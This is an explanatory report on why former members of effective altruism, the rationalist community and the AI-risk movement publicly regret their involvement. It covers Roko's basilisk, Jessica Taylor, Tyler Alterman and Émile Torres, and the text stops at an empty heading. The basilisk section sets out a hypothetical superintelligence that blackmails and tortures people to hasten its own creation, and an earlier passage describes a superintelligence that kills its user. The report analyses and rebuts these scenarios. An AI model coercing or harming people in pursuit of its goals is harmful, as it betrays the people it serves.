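# Why former participants in effective altruism and the AI-risk movement publicly regret their involvement

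## The movement and four kinds of public regret

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, formed around 2011, that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It overlaps with the rationalist community, the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the site LessWrong, whose members set out to reason better and began to worry about artificial intelligence (AI) early. Much of the campaign to warn that AI could destroy humanity grew out of these two groups. Since 2010, people who funded that campaign, founded its organisations, promoted its arguments or simply joined it have said in public that they regret their part. Some now think the arguments were mistaken. Others still accept the arguments but think that spreading them did harm, or blame the people involved. A further group expresses no regret and denies ever having belonged.

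"The movement" here means the EA, rationalist and AI-risk circles together. Few people belong to all three equally, and what a person regrets often depends on which one they joined first.

### What members believed

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrived at the idea by sorting dangers according to how many people they threaten and how severe the harm would be. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. A conventional world war, however terrible, does not qualify because humanity could recover from it.

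Bostrom's list already included AI, under the heading of badly programmed superintelligence. In his example, people tell a machine far cleverer than themselves to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom listed the sudden routes to extinction in rough order of probability and put this one fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Others in the movement came to rank it much higher. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99%, according to a TIME profile (2023).

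Longtermism is a moral view, separate from the fear of AI. William MacAskill's *'Longtermism'* (2019) defines it as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time"; strong longtermism holds that it is "the" key priority. The usual case for longtermism has three premises: people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, there could be an enormous number of them, and what we do today can predictably affect how their lives go. A person can fear AI without accepting any of these premises, because expecting AI to kill everybody within a few decades is reason enough to worry on behalf of people alive now. A member can therefore give up longtermism and still fear AI, or stop fearing AI and remain a longtermist.

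EA's first focus was poverty. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical history, traces its moral argument to a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that since you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also give up a comparable sum to save a child far away. The choice of charity then matters a great deal. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to EA, has estimated that about $5,000 given to a good malaria charity could save a life.

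Adding longtermism changes the result of the same arithmetic. Suppose the future could hold a hundred trillion lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100,000 of them on average, and saving that many people through malaria charities at $5,000 each would cost $500 million. On such figures, almost any plausible work against extinction beats almost any work against disease. Berkey, an early member who spoke to the student magazine 34th Street (2026), said that next to extinction, global poverty becomes "a rounding error". Quillette objects that donors can count bed nets and malaria deaths but have almost no way to tell whether an AI safety grant has lowered the risk at all. Members who accept everything else in EA still disagree about whether one-in-a-billion estimates mean anything.

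### How the circles came together

The rationalists worried about AI before the effective altruists did. Yudkowsky ran a small nonprofit devoted to the problem, and The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) says his essays on LessWrong became "a manual for the Rationalist community". Shared houses for rationalists opened in New York and Boston, and groups met in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. EA's founders were mostly in Oxford and mostly thinking about charity, but the movement's name has an earlier link to the rationalists. In January 2003 a contributor called Anand wrote a page entitled "EffectiveAltruism" on the SL4 wiki, a site for people interested in superhuman intelligence. Anand described work on the Singularity (the expected arrival of such intelligence) as the most effectively altruistic work anyone could do.

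The Oxford group seems to have arrived at the phrase independently. It needed a name for an umbrella legal body for two young organisations: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Until then the working term for a committed member had been "super-hardcore do-gooder". MacAskill recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people voted and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. MacAskill had thought the phrase too abstract to catch on. In March 2012, in *A Name for a Movement?*, Jeff Kaufman was still considering eight names and leaning towards "Smart Giving", but by February 2013 Kaufman noted that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism".

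LessWrong readers took to EA early. In the 2014 EA Survey, a regular poll of the community, 39.1% of respondents said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than named any other source. By 2024 that share had dropped to single digits. EA also overlapped with extinction-risk research in Oxford, where Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, worked on these risks at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

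Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving. There he argued for "hits-based" giving, which accepts that more than nine in ten projects may fail as long as the rare success is big enough. This approach made room for work on AI risk, most of which GiveWell's demand for evidence would have ruled out. According to Quillette, Open Philanthropy has put hundreds of millions of dollars into that work.

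The paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* concludes that the circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. That description fits the AI-safety end of the movement better than the movement as a whole. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

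The main dates are these:

- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, which later becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- 2009: Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, and Ord and MacAskill start Giving What We Can.
- 2011: The vote in Oxford, in early December, gives EA its name.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines cleverer than people could escape human control.
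- 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA, and a court later convicts him of fraud.
- 2026: In September, officials of the Trump administration begin attacking EA by name, as Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported.

### Joining, and what it meant to belong

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary student whose path, it says, approximates a real one. The student studies computer science at an American research university, worries about the ethics of the technology and joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*. Through the group, the student finds web forums and begins to ask how to do the most good with a career. The student takes a job at a technology company building large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots,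 and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants, building a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The share of EA Survey respondents who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours rose from about 3 to 5% in 2014 and 2015 to nearly 16% in 2024. Only personal contacts, at 17.9%, introduced more people.

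The 2024 survey had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that 68.8% of respondents were male, 75% were white and 70% were left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4.

Many of these people take part in EA only by reading and donating regularly, but the most committed also find their friends there. When respondents to the 2019 survey were asked how many people in EA they felt able to turn to, the most common answer was none. Yet 60.7% of the most engaged group had more than ten such people, compared with 13.7% of the next most engaged group and under 2% of everyone else. The ideas usually came first and the social life after. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* reproduces a passage in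 which women who spoke to Bloomberg described being drawn in by the ideas and then going to parties at group houses or joining chat groups with hundreds of like-minded people.

At the centre of the movement, work and private life could overlap almost completely. *In mild defence of the social/professional overlap in EA* is by a London freelancer who worked mostly for EA clients, had many EA friends and was dating two other members. The essay defends this way of living, arguing that friends trust one another at work and that people in a medieval village also farmed, drank and worshipped with the same neighbours. But it admits that the writer felt so "locked in" for a while that it was hard to think clearly about whether EA's ideas were true. It helped to realise, after a session with a coach, that most of these friends would stay friends with someone who had stopped agreeing.

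Julia Wise, a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in *Power dynamics between people in EA* (2022) that some power in EA is obvious, such as a manager's over an employee, but some is easy to miss, such as having friends who make grants and listen to you. Seven women connected to EA told TIME about misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault, which they partly blamed on the mixing of professional and private life. The Centre's community health team replied that the article did not accurately convey how the team and the community behave.

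A member in this position who publicly doubts the ideas could lose a job, a home and a partner. That risk is a reason to take a public change of mind seriously, and to expect some doubters to keep quiet.

### Four categories

Public statements by former participants fall into four broad types. The examples in the table are invented, and no real person said them.

| Category | What the person now holds | Invented example |
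|---|---|---|
| Regret over ideas | The claims they promoted are false, or harmful as ideas. | "I taught a hundred students that AI would probably kill them, and the argument I used was a bad one." |
| Regret over effects | The claims still stand, but spreading or acting on them made things worse. | "AI may well kill us, and my talks about how powerful it would be sent investors running to build it." |
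| Regret over the community | The movement's conduct, leaders or culture were at fault, whatever the merit of its claims. | "I brought my friends into a circle that protected its donors and punished complaints, and I wish I hadn't." |
| Distancing | They had little or no tie to the movement, although there is a record of one; they express no regret. | "I went to some of their dinners years ago, but I was never one of them." |

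The table includes distancing, which is not really regret, because the two are easy to confuse from outside. In both, a person steps away from a past association, but someone who regrets the association admits it, while someone who distances themselves denies or downplays it. The denial may be honest. EA has no leader and no general membership roll, and one conference-goer told AFP that it is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". A person could take a grant, speak at a conference and share most of the values without ever having thought of themselves as an effective altruist.

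One person can fit several categories. A researcher who falls out with colleagues over how they treated a critic may reexamine those colleagues' arguments and come to regret both the company they kept and the ideas. Regret over ideas and regret over effects conflict only when they concern the same claim at the same time. Someone might reject longtermism but still believe that AI is dangerous and regret having helped speed up its development.

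### Which cases count

To count as a case, a person must have a documented earlier role, such as holding a job, donating, publishing an argument or founding an organization. They must also have made a public statement, in their own words, that gives an identifiable reason for their regret.

The person must have had a role, because people who only watched from outside may be excellent critics but have no involvement of their own to regret. They must express the regret in their own words, because nearly everyone concerned is alive and the quarrels are bitter. A friend's account of their private feelings or a journalist's guess is not enough. They must also give a reason, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the trouble lay in the ideas, their effects or the people. Distancing meets this last condition only loosely, since someone who denies a tie may explain why the label is wrong without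 explaining why they are rejecting it now.

This strict test will miss people who regret their involvement but never say so, particularly if they still work in the field. That seems a better error than attributing regret to a living person who has not expressed it.

Resigning, criticising and regretting are separate acts, though press coverage tends to conflate them. People resign from a role for money, for their health or for a better job, and may still believe everything they did before. Criticising means judging the movement, which members constantly do without leaving. Wise, for example, wrote about the abuse of power while on the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Regretting means judging one's own past. It requires a statement such as "I was wrong to argue that" or "I wish I had not joined", though the word "regret" need not appear.

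EA has a customary form for departures, the exit post, a public essay in which a member announces that they are leaving and explains why. Exit posts usually contain criticism, but not all express regret, and some writers say they would do it all again. People can also regret a single campaign, grant or recruit and keep working at the same organisation.

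## Roko's basilisk and accounts of psychological harm

The earliest well-known case is that of a prolific LessWrong contributor who went by the name Roko. He published a thought experiment on the site in July 2010, and by December he was writing that he wished he had never encountered the ideas behind it. He said that knowing them had put him in danger, but he did not say that they were false or that the people who taught them were bad. Two later members, Jessica Taylor in 2021 and Tyler Alterman in 2022, also wrote about being harmed, but their harm came from working and living by the movement's ideas.

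### The post of July 2010

Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute at the time, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki critical of LessWrong. On 22 July he posted an essay on what he called the altruist's burden. If one cause matters more than anything else, how does a good person give it everything without guilt about the people they neglect? He mentioned an important figure in the field whose partner was pressing for less time on existential risk and more on the relationship. The next day he posted some "solutions", and the thought experiment was among them. It runs roughly like this:

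1. Somebody eventually builds a superintelligent AI that carries out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky called this goal "coherent extrapolated volition", and it was the outcome the Singularity Institute hoped for.
2. Such an AI would save a great many lives. More than 150,000 people die every day, so by its own values it should have existed sooner.
3. The AI cannot change its past, but people living before it can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish anyone who knew about existential risk and held back money, some of them will give more.
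4. An AI that really does carry out such punishments would therefore get built earlier than one that doesn't, which gives it a reason to carry them out.
5. The threat can only move people who have thought of it. The AI would punish them and leave everybody else alone, so a person who reads the argument becomes a possible target.

If the victims were long dead by then, the AI could punish simulations of them. That would matter to people who believe, as many on LessWrong did, that an exact copy of your mind is you. Roko wrote that the future might be "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". Readers named the idea the "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

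Step 4 rests on a real dispute in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, though it looks absurd at first. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are playing against an exact copy of yourself. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, you should defect, because your choice cannot affect your copy's choice and defecting pays more whatever the copy does. You then get $1 each. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which treats the two choices as one decision made in two places. Under that theory, you cooperate and both of you get $10.

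Roko extended this to agents who exist at different times. *Roko's basilisk*, the page on LessWrong's own wiki, explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob will exist only in the future, but Alice has read his source code and knows that he will reward her if she leaves him money and hurt her if she doesn't. Her knowledge makes the threat effective before Bob exists. If Bob reasons causally, he won't bother to punish her afterwards, and Alice can see that too, but if he reasons as Yudkowsky proposed, it seems he might.

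*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post from 2015, says Roko was giving a reason not to build an AI of this kind, although people often describe his post as a plea for donations. RationalWiki partly supports this reading, since it quotes him arguing for a different design that could not use punishment on people who work against extinction. He also suggested that worried donors could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to giving away the winnings, because on the "many worlds" reading of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer is bound to win. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

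### The deletion and the ban

Roko had added that one person at the Singularity Institute was worried enough by the idea to have terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky's reply began "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and went on in capitals. He wrote that thinking in detail about a superintelligence that might blackmail you is the only thing that could give it a motive to do so. Within four hours he had deleted the post and its discussion, leaving a notice that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He also banned the subject from the site, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

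Yudkowsky has denied at length that he believed in the basilisk, though outsiders mostly concluded that he did. In comments reproduced on LessWrong's wiki, he wrote that Roko's scenario was obviously wrong to him, but he feared that somebody might find a repaired version that worked. Since no reader stood to gain anything from the idea, he saw no reason to leave it up. He was also indignant that Roko had published it despite thinking the danger might be real. He has called his shouting foolish and the deletion "a huge mistake".

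The ban made the basilisk famous. It also removed the comments under the post, which contained many of the best arguments against the idea, so frightened readers could not find them on LessWrong. Some wrote to RationalWiki's editors for help, and the editors wrote their article in response. It is less clear how many people were frightened. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and former readers, 1,606 people answered a question about whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of these, 79.4% said no, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% simply said yes. The respondents were self-selected, and the question counted even slight anxiety. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* notes that later writers dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated. That seems fair for the readership as a whole, although a few people were distressed enough to ask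 for help.

### Why the argument fails

Most LessWrong users rejected the argument when they read it. The simplest objection is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Once it exists, torturing people for what they failed to donate uses up resources and cannot make it exist any earlier. This objection is enough for a causal decision theorist to reject the argument, and LessWrong's wiki describes causal decision theory as the most popular theory among people who work in the field.

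Someone who prefers a theory like Yudkowsky's needs a further answer, and Yudkowsky has given two. First, Bob's threat works only because Alice has read Bob's source code, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a future superintelligence. Since people lack it, the AI would do best to let them believe in the punishment and then not use resources to carry it out. Second, a person can adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail, which removes the reason for making the threat.

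In a similar case that Yudkowsky worked through elsewhere, two people must agree on how to split $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below five in six, so the person making the demand would get just under $5 on average and gain nothing by asking for more than a fair half. According to the wiki, nobody has yet turned this reasoning into a formal proof that a rational agent can always make itself immune to blackmail.

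Other critics argued that a different superintelligence might punish people for the donations that Roko's would reward, and that there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. Philosophers call this the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The journal article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats thought experiments like Roko's as implicit religion.

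The argument also depends on many premises. The AI must be built, be able to reconstruct you, reason in the right way, consider torture worth the resources, and so on. If nine independent premises are each as likely as not, the chance that all nine are true is about 1 in 500, and hardly any critic would give most of these premises even odds.

When a commenter suggested that even a one-in-a-billion probability was too high, Roko replied that 10^50 lives were at stake, and that so large a number could outweigh so small a chance. Multiplying probabilities by the number of lives at stake also leads longtermists to prefer work on preventing extinction to work on malaria. Anyone who accepts this reasoning without limit will find it hard to dismiss a threat because it is very unlikely. This may be why the basilisk frightened a few committed members but seemed silly to most outsiders.

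### "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas"

Roko deleted all his posts and comments and left the site. He came back briefly in December 2010 as "FormallyknownasRoko" in *Best career models for doing research?*, a career-advice thread that had drifted into an argument about the deletions. He took Yudkowsky's side. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes him as writing that three smart people now thought it was a bad idea to spread the material, though two of them had at first thought it was fine. He regretted posting it because of its effects.

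On 9 December he wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He wished he had never followed the first link that led him to transhumanism (the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits) and from there to the singularity. He said his mind had come across tools that could do it great harm through a moment's carelessness, and he put the chance of that harm at "more like 1/500 type numbers".

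A person who gives a threat a 1 in 500 chance has not rejected the theory behind it. In this report's terms, Roko's regret is over ideas that are harmful to hold and may still be true. It is the clearest such case in this survey, because the supposed danger lay in knowing about the idea, whatever anybody did with it.

In another comment in the thread, which from its content must be Roko's, the writer gives a more ordinary reason for his unhappiness. He had gone to the Singularity Institute and to Oxford to learn more and came away "seriously disappointed". He wrote that he had learned that most people are irrational and selfish, that anyone who tries to help bears the whole burden and will almost certainly have no effect, and that the future is "an impending train wreck". He did not think this was worth five years of his life. One reader replied that the train was still worth trying to save,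 and offered a hug. Another thought he sounded depressed and suggested he focus for a while on what he wanted for himself. The writer hardly mentions the basilisk here, and seems to have been worn down by caring about something enormous that he could not affect. Roko had described a similar burden the day before the famous post.

Roko returned to the subject in 2020, when he compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said that the many-gods objection defeats both. By then he no longer took the threat seriously. According to RationalWiki, he tried to leave LessWrong's ideas behind entirely. If so, he did not keep it up, and he was posting on LessWrong again in the 2020s.

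### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

Taylor was a researcher at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) from 2015 to 2017. Her work there included quantilizers, a design for an AI that picks at random among its better options because the very best one might be dangerously extreme. She also attended events around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and had close ties to MIRI.

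Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong in October 2021. She explained that she had written little in public about those years largely because she had been afraid. She changed her mind partly because Zoe Curzi, a former member of a group called Leverage Research, had just described her own bad experience there, and LessWrong readers had received it well. She was also responding to a commenter who had praised the established rationalist communities for having norms that prevent that sort of thing. Taylor argued that much of what troubled readers about Leverage had happened around MIRI and CFAR too. She described secrecy about research, even between colleagues, and a constant fear that AI would soon destroy the world. In 2017 she had what she called a psychotic break and spent time in hospital.

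She also criticized MIRI's research, writing in the discussion that it had published much less good work since 2017 and that she did not believe its secret research matched its earlier public work. She allowed that disillusionment might be making her exaggerate the change. She said that in 2017 she had been a "dissident" who thought CFAR was corrupt and who tried to gather people into a separate group after attempts to talk to CFAR failed. She stood by her account of what had gone wrong but did not call the whole enterprise a cult, and she thought ordinary companies could do comparable damage to their employees.

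Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is among the most widely read in the rationalist community, offered a competing explanation in the comments. He wrote that Taylor had belonged to a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI many years earlier and now regarded it as corrupt. Alexander said its members believed that ordinary society damages everybody and that they had to "jailbreak" themselves from it through gruelling conversations and sometimes psychedelic drugs. He thought this circle, not MIRI or CFAR, was responsible for what had happened to her. Alexander later added a note saying he had spoken to Vassar, who disagreed.

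The comment changed how readers saw the post. Taylor's score fell from above 200 votes to 61 by the time she wrote her follow-up, while Alexander's comment stood at 382. Yudkowsky was among those who thought that leaving Vassar out had been a serious oversight. Taylor responded to this criticism in *Occupational Infohazards*. An infohazard is information that harms the people who learn it, and Yudkowsky had classed the basilisk as one. Her title attributes the hazard to the job, because researchers who are paid to imagine how AI might go wrong spend their days with frightening scenarios. She objected that readers had treated Alexander's version of her life as more informative than her own.

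Her former colleagues were mostly gentler. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that he was sad about her experience, had valued her research and believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. He hesitated to say more because a former employer who joins the argument can scare other people out of speaking. Another commenter guessed that an average American observer would be at least ten times more horrified by the life of a random member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by that of a random MIRI or CFAR employee.

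Taylor and Alexander contradict each other if each means to name the only cause, but both could be partly right. Someone who is frightened by her work and feels unable to discuss it with her colleagues has good reason to seek out critics who already think the institution is rotten. One person's history cannot show how much each cause mattered, and neither can the votes. The votes do suggest what a member risks by publishing an account like this, since within days the argument had moved from how the institutions behaved to who her friends had been.

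### Tyler Alterman and the garden of ends

Alterman, an organiser in EA's early years, wrote about a demand he had made of himself rather than about particular institutions, as Taylor had. *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), posted on the EA Forum, describes a time when the duty to do good had taken over his life. He allowed himself friendship, love, rest and dancing only so far as they made him more useful. He looked for a source of this duty outside himself and found none. He concluded that he had wanted other people to flourish all along, and had used that wish to coerce himself.

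He also thought that it had damaged his health. In the discussion he tentatively suggested that the effort to maximise had caused stress, the stress had upset his digestion, and the resulting illness had caused more stress.

Alterman remained altruistic but gave up the belief that altruism outranks everything else a person values. When a commenter counted him among those who had broken with EA, he replied that he agreed very much with its broad philosophy. He wanted EA to build communities in which members don't have to choose between a good life and doing good, an idea he called "fractal altruism". His essay expresses regret over the idea of unlimited obligation and the years he spent obeying it, but it does not announce a departure from EA.

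In the discussion, a commenter seemed to regard the wish for love or pleasure as a lower, more animal part of a person, which morality should rule over. Alterman answered that his wish to help strangers had come from the same place as his other wishes. He asked why goals he had adopted because of his own values should now count for more than everything else he valued. A strict utilitarian would say that other people's suffering matters just as much however he feels about it. The essay won't persuade anybody who holds that view, but it explains how someone can stop holding it and still give to charity.

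The urgency of AI makes the problem harder, because five years without dancing seems a small sacrifice if machines may kill everyone within that time. A reader who thanked Alterman for the essay raised this argument and mostly rejected it. The reader wrote that talented young people who burn themselves out in despair make altruism look like a life of suffering, which puts off the people the movement needs over the long run. A member who expects AGI very soon might not care about the long run. The reader did not expect it soon, but thought that even if it came soon, people who looked after one another's whole lives might trust each other more and coordinate better.

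### When groups go wrong

Most people who read LessWrong or join EA never go through anything like this, so the ideas alone cannot explain it. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan's essay for the magazine Asterisk, looks for the conditions that make the difference. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, writes that it has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and that two of them came to believe they were dealing with demons.

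The Ruffian, a newsletter that summarises the essay, lists Leverage and the Zizians among them. Leverage employees held long, intense sessions "debugging" one another's minds. The Zizians are followers of a blogger known as Ziz, and one of them and a Border Patrol agent died in a gun battle in Vermont. The newsletter says most rationalists are appalled by the Zizians.

Brennan traces part of the attraction to early essays in which Yudkowsky seems to promise that anyone who learns to think properly can become brilliant and help decide the future of humanity. People who arrive hoping for that are easily disappointed, and some look for a teacher who will fulfil the promise. The groups that went wrong tended to believe that the fate of the world depended on them. They spent a lot of time analysing each other's psychology and comparatively little on work whose results an outsider could check.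 Members often lived and worked with the same few people, so when they began to have doubts, they had hardly anyone outside the group to ask.

Brennan's explanation fits Roko's regret poorly, since he wrote mainly about ideas he had read and thought through for himself. It fits Alterman's only partly, because he shared the sense of enormous stakes but had no leader pressuring him. It fits Taylor's case best, though witnesses disagree about which group did the harm. The explanation works best for small, closed circles and is not a criticism of everyone who read the same essays. Brennan uses the word "cult" only for those few groups, while Émile Torres, a former longtermist, has applied it much more widely.

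## Émile Torres, from longtermist author to critic

Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, has reversed their position more completely than anyone else in this survey. For about ten years they wrote books and papers, mostly under the name Phil Torres, on how humanity might avoid extinction, and called this one of the most important tasks there is. Since 2021 they have argued that the movement built around that task is a danger to humanity.

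### A decade of writing about extinction

Torres came to the subject through the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which they read around 2006. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls being horrified at first. Kurzweil had written in an earlier book that a planet going through this stage of technology had a "better than even chance" of surviving it, which he considered optimistic. Torres thought perhaps nobody should build such technologies. Over time, Kurzweil's book persuaded Torres that nobody could stop this progress and that superintelligence was "inevitable". Torres came to embrace what they had feared, and ten years later worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel.

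Torres's CV lists a paper on transhumanism in 2009 and then a steady run of articles on global risk. The main work is the 2017 book *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, with a foreword by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In it, according to the publisher's description, Torres argues that avoiding an existential catastrophe "should be among our highest moral priorities". An academic *Book Review* praised it as the best book available for "captivating new scholars to the field", so it also served to recruit people. Torres's HuffPost contributor page, *Phil Torres*, described an author trying to raise the probability, "however slightly", that humanity has a long and happy life. Torres later attacked the movement for caring so much about slight changes in that probability.

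Much of Torres's early work concerned what they called agential risk. While other scholars asked which technologies could end the world, Torres asked who would want to use them. Writing on the EA Forum as philosophytorres, they explained that a 2016 paper had separated annihilation from permanent stagnation in Bostrom's definition of existential risk because each implies that we should fear different people.

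Some of this work is now awkward. In a 2015 magazine article on apocalyptic terrorism, Torres wrote that if even 1% of the 2.76 billion Muslims forecast for 2050 held "active apocalyptic" views, humanity could face an unprecedented catastrophe. Torres noted that this share, which was a supposition, would be 27.6 million people, about twenty times the active US military. A co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who posts as Sean_o_h, quoted the passage in the discussion under Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021). He called the supposition "pure nonsense" and the article fear-mongering, but added that Torres's views on Islam had since become more nuanced.

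Torres was never a fully orthodox longtermist. In a 2018 paper, Torres reassessed "maxipok", Bostrom's rule that we should maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome for humanity, in light of the suffering that space colonies might cause.

### Dating the change

In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) dates their change of view to 2019. A colleague at CSER told them that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed, but "just a few months later" was "basically on board".

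Torres showed no public sign of a break that year. They were a visiting scholar at the centre from March to June. In May they gave a podcast interview, *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019), as a researcher in the field, and at a conference at the centre they argued for making the survival of our lineage "a global priority". Torres announced their first long critique, a short online book, on the EA Forum in early 2021, in a post called *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* The post opens "It's been a year, but I finally wrote up my critique", which suggests Torres already had a critique in mind by early 2020. This fits the later account.

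Torres's publications, however, suggest a slower change than "a few months". At the end of the short book, Torres hopes to "help rehabilitate" longtermism, as a reformer would. In July 2021, in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres told readers to care about the long term but added "don't be a longtermist". By October, in Aeon's *Against longtermism*, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Perhaps Torres turned against EA as a movement within months but kept hoping to save longtermism as an idea. Either way, two years passed between the colleague's remark and the full public rejection.

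Torres continued to believe that AI could kill everybody, and in 2022 published an article in The Washington Post on human extinction as a possible side effect of AI. But they gave up the moral theory about why extinction matters and the belief that nobody could stop the technology.

### The argument from enormous numbers

Torres's main moral argument can be set out in steps:

1. People matter equally whenever they live.
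2. Creating a happy person is a benefit of the same kind as saving one, so a happy life that could exist should exist.
3. The number of possible future lives is enormous. Bostrom's figure is 10^58 if people live as digital minds in computers spread across the universe.
4. The right action is whichever has the best expected result.
5. A tiny cut in the risk of extinction can therefore outweigh the deaths of millions of people now, and a leader who believed this could justify an atrocity.

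Torres accepts the first step. In *Current Affairs*, they urge sacrifices for people who will suffer from climate change centuries from now. They reject the second step, as they explained in *Highway to Hell*, a Population Balance podcast interview. The second step allows that bringing a new person into the world may be a greater benefit than giving $100 to someone who already exists, which Torres finds very counterintuitive. They think we owe a great deal to whoever comes after us, but don't owe it to anyone to make sure those people exist.

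In the short book's most startling example, there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone in Germany is about to wipe out humanity. If a hundred trillion future lives are at stake, the expected loss is 100 million lives. That is more than Germany's population, so destroying the whole country with nuclear weapons would reduce the expected loss of life.

Longtermists have several answers. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* says that longtermism is a view about what to prioritise, and that its leading organisations publish arguments against doing harm for good ends, a limit philosophers call a side-constraint. It adds that longtermists take moral uncertainty seriously, which counts against any drastic act that only one theory recommends. It also says that Bostrom is not a consequentialist (someone who judges acts only by their results) and was among the first to warn against letting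 expected value alone guide action. Belfield notes that the Germany case is a familiar objection to every form of consequentialism. Longtermism can rest on other foundations, such as our obligations to the past generations who left us the world.

These answers reject the argument at step 4, since a person can accept the first three steps and still refuse to bomb Germany. But the refusal has to come from some other part of their morality, because the first three steps give no reason for it. So longtermism's safety depends on how firmly its followers hold to those moral limits when the stakes look cosmic. One EA Forum reader asked Torres how likely it was that, within a century, a genocide justified largely by EA's longtermism would kill a million people or more. The question is a good one because the disagreement is now over a forecast of what people will do. *Remarks about Longtermism*, by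 an employee of Bostrom's institute, disputes that forecast and objects that Torres greatly overstates the doctrine's influence.

Belfield also denies that longtermists need to rely on tiny probabilities. Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks the right policies could cut the risk by 1 to 10%. A reader called jtm, who had put Torres's book on a course syllabus, agreed with much of Belfield's response but objected that a donor can achieve far less than a good policy would. For example, $50 million can't buy an arms-control treaty, though it might raise the chance of getting one by a few percent. jtm concluded that anyone who focuses on existential risk probably has to accept trading lives now for very small reductions in risk.

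The sharpest disagreement is over the second step. The *Response* asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. People who had wanted children would suffer, but the essay argues that more would be lost, because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Many people share that intuition, as well as Torres's feeling that you can't wrong someone by never creating them. No theory in population ethics satisfies both, and the *Response* points out that every theory has highly counterintuitive results. Torres's example therefore doesn't refute the second step, but it shows that longtermism depends on a contested premise when it counts the unborn.

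### Quotations and their context

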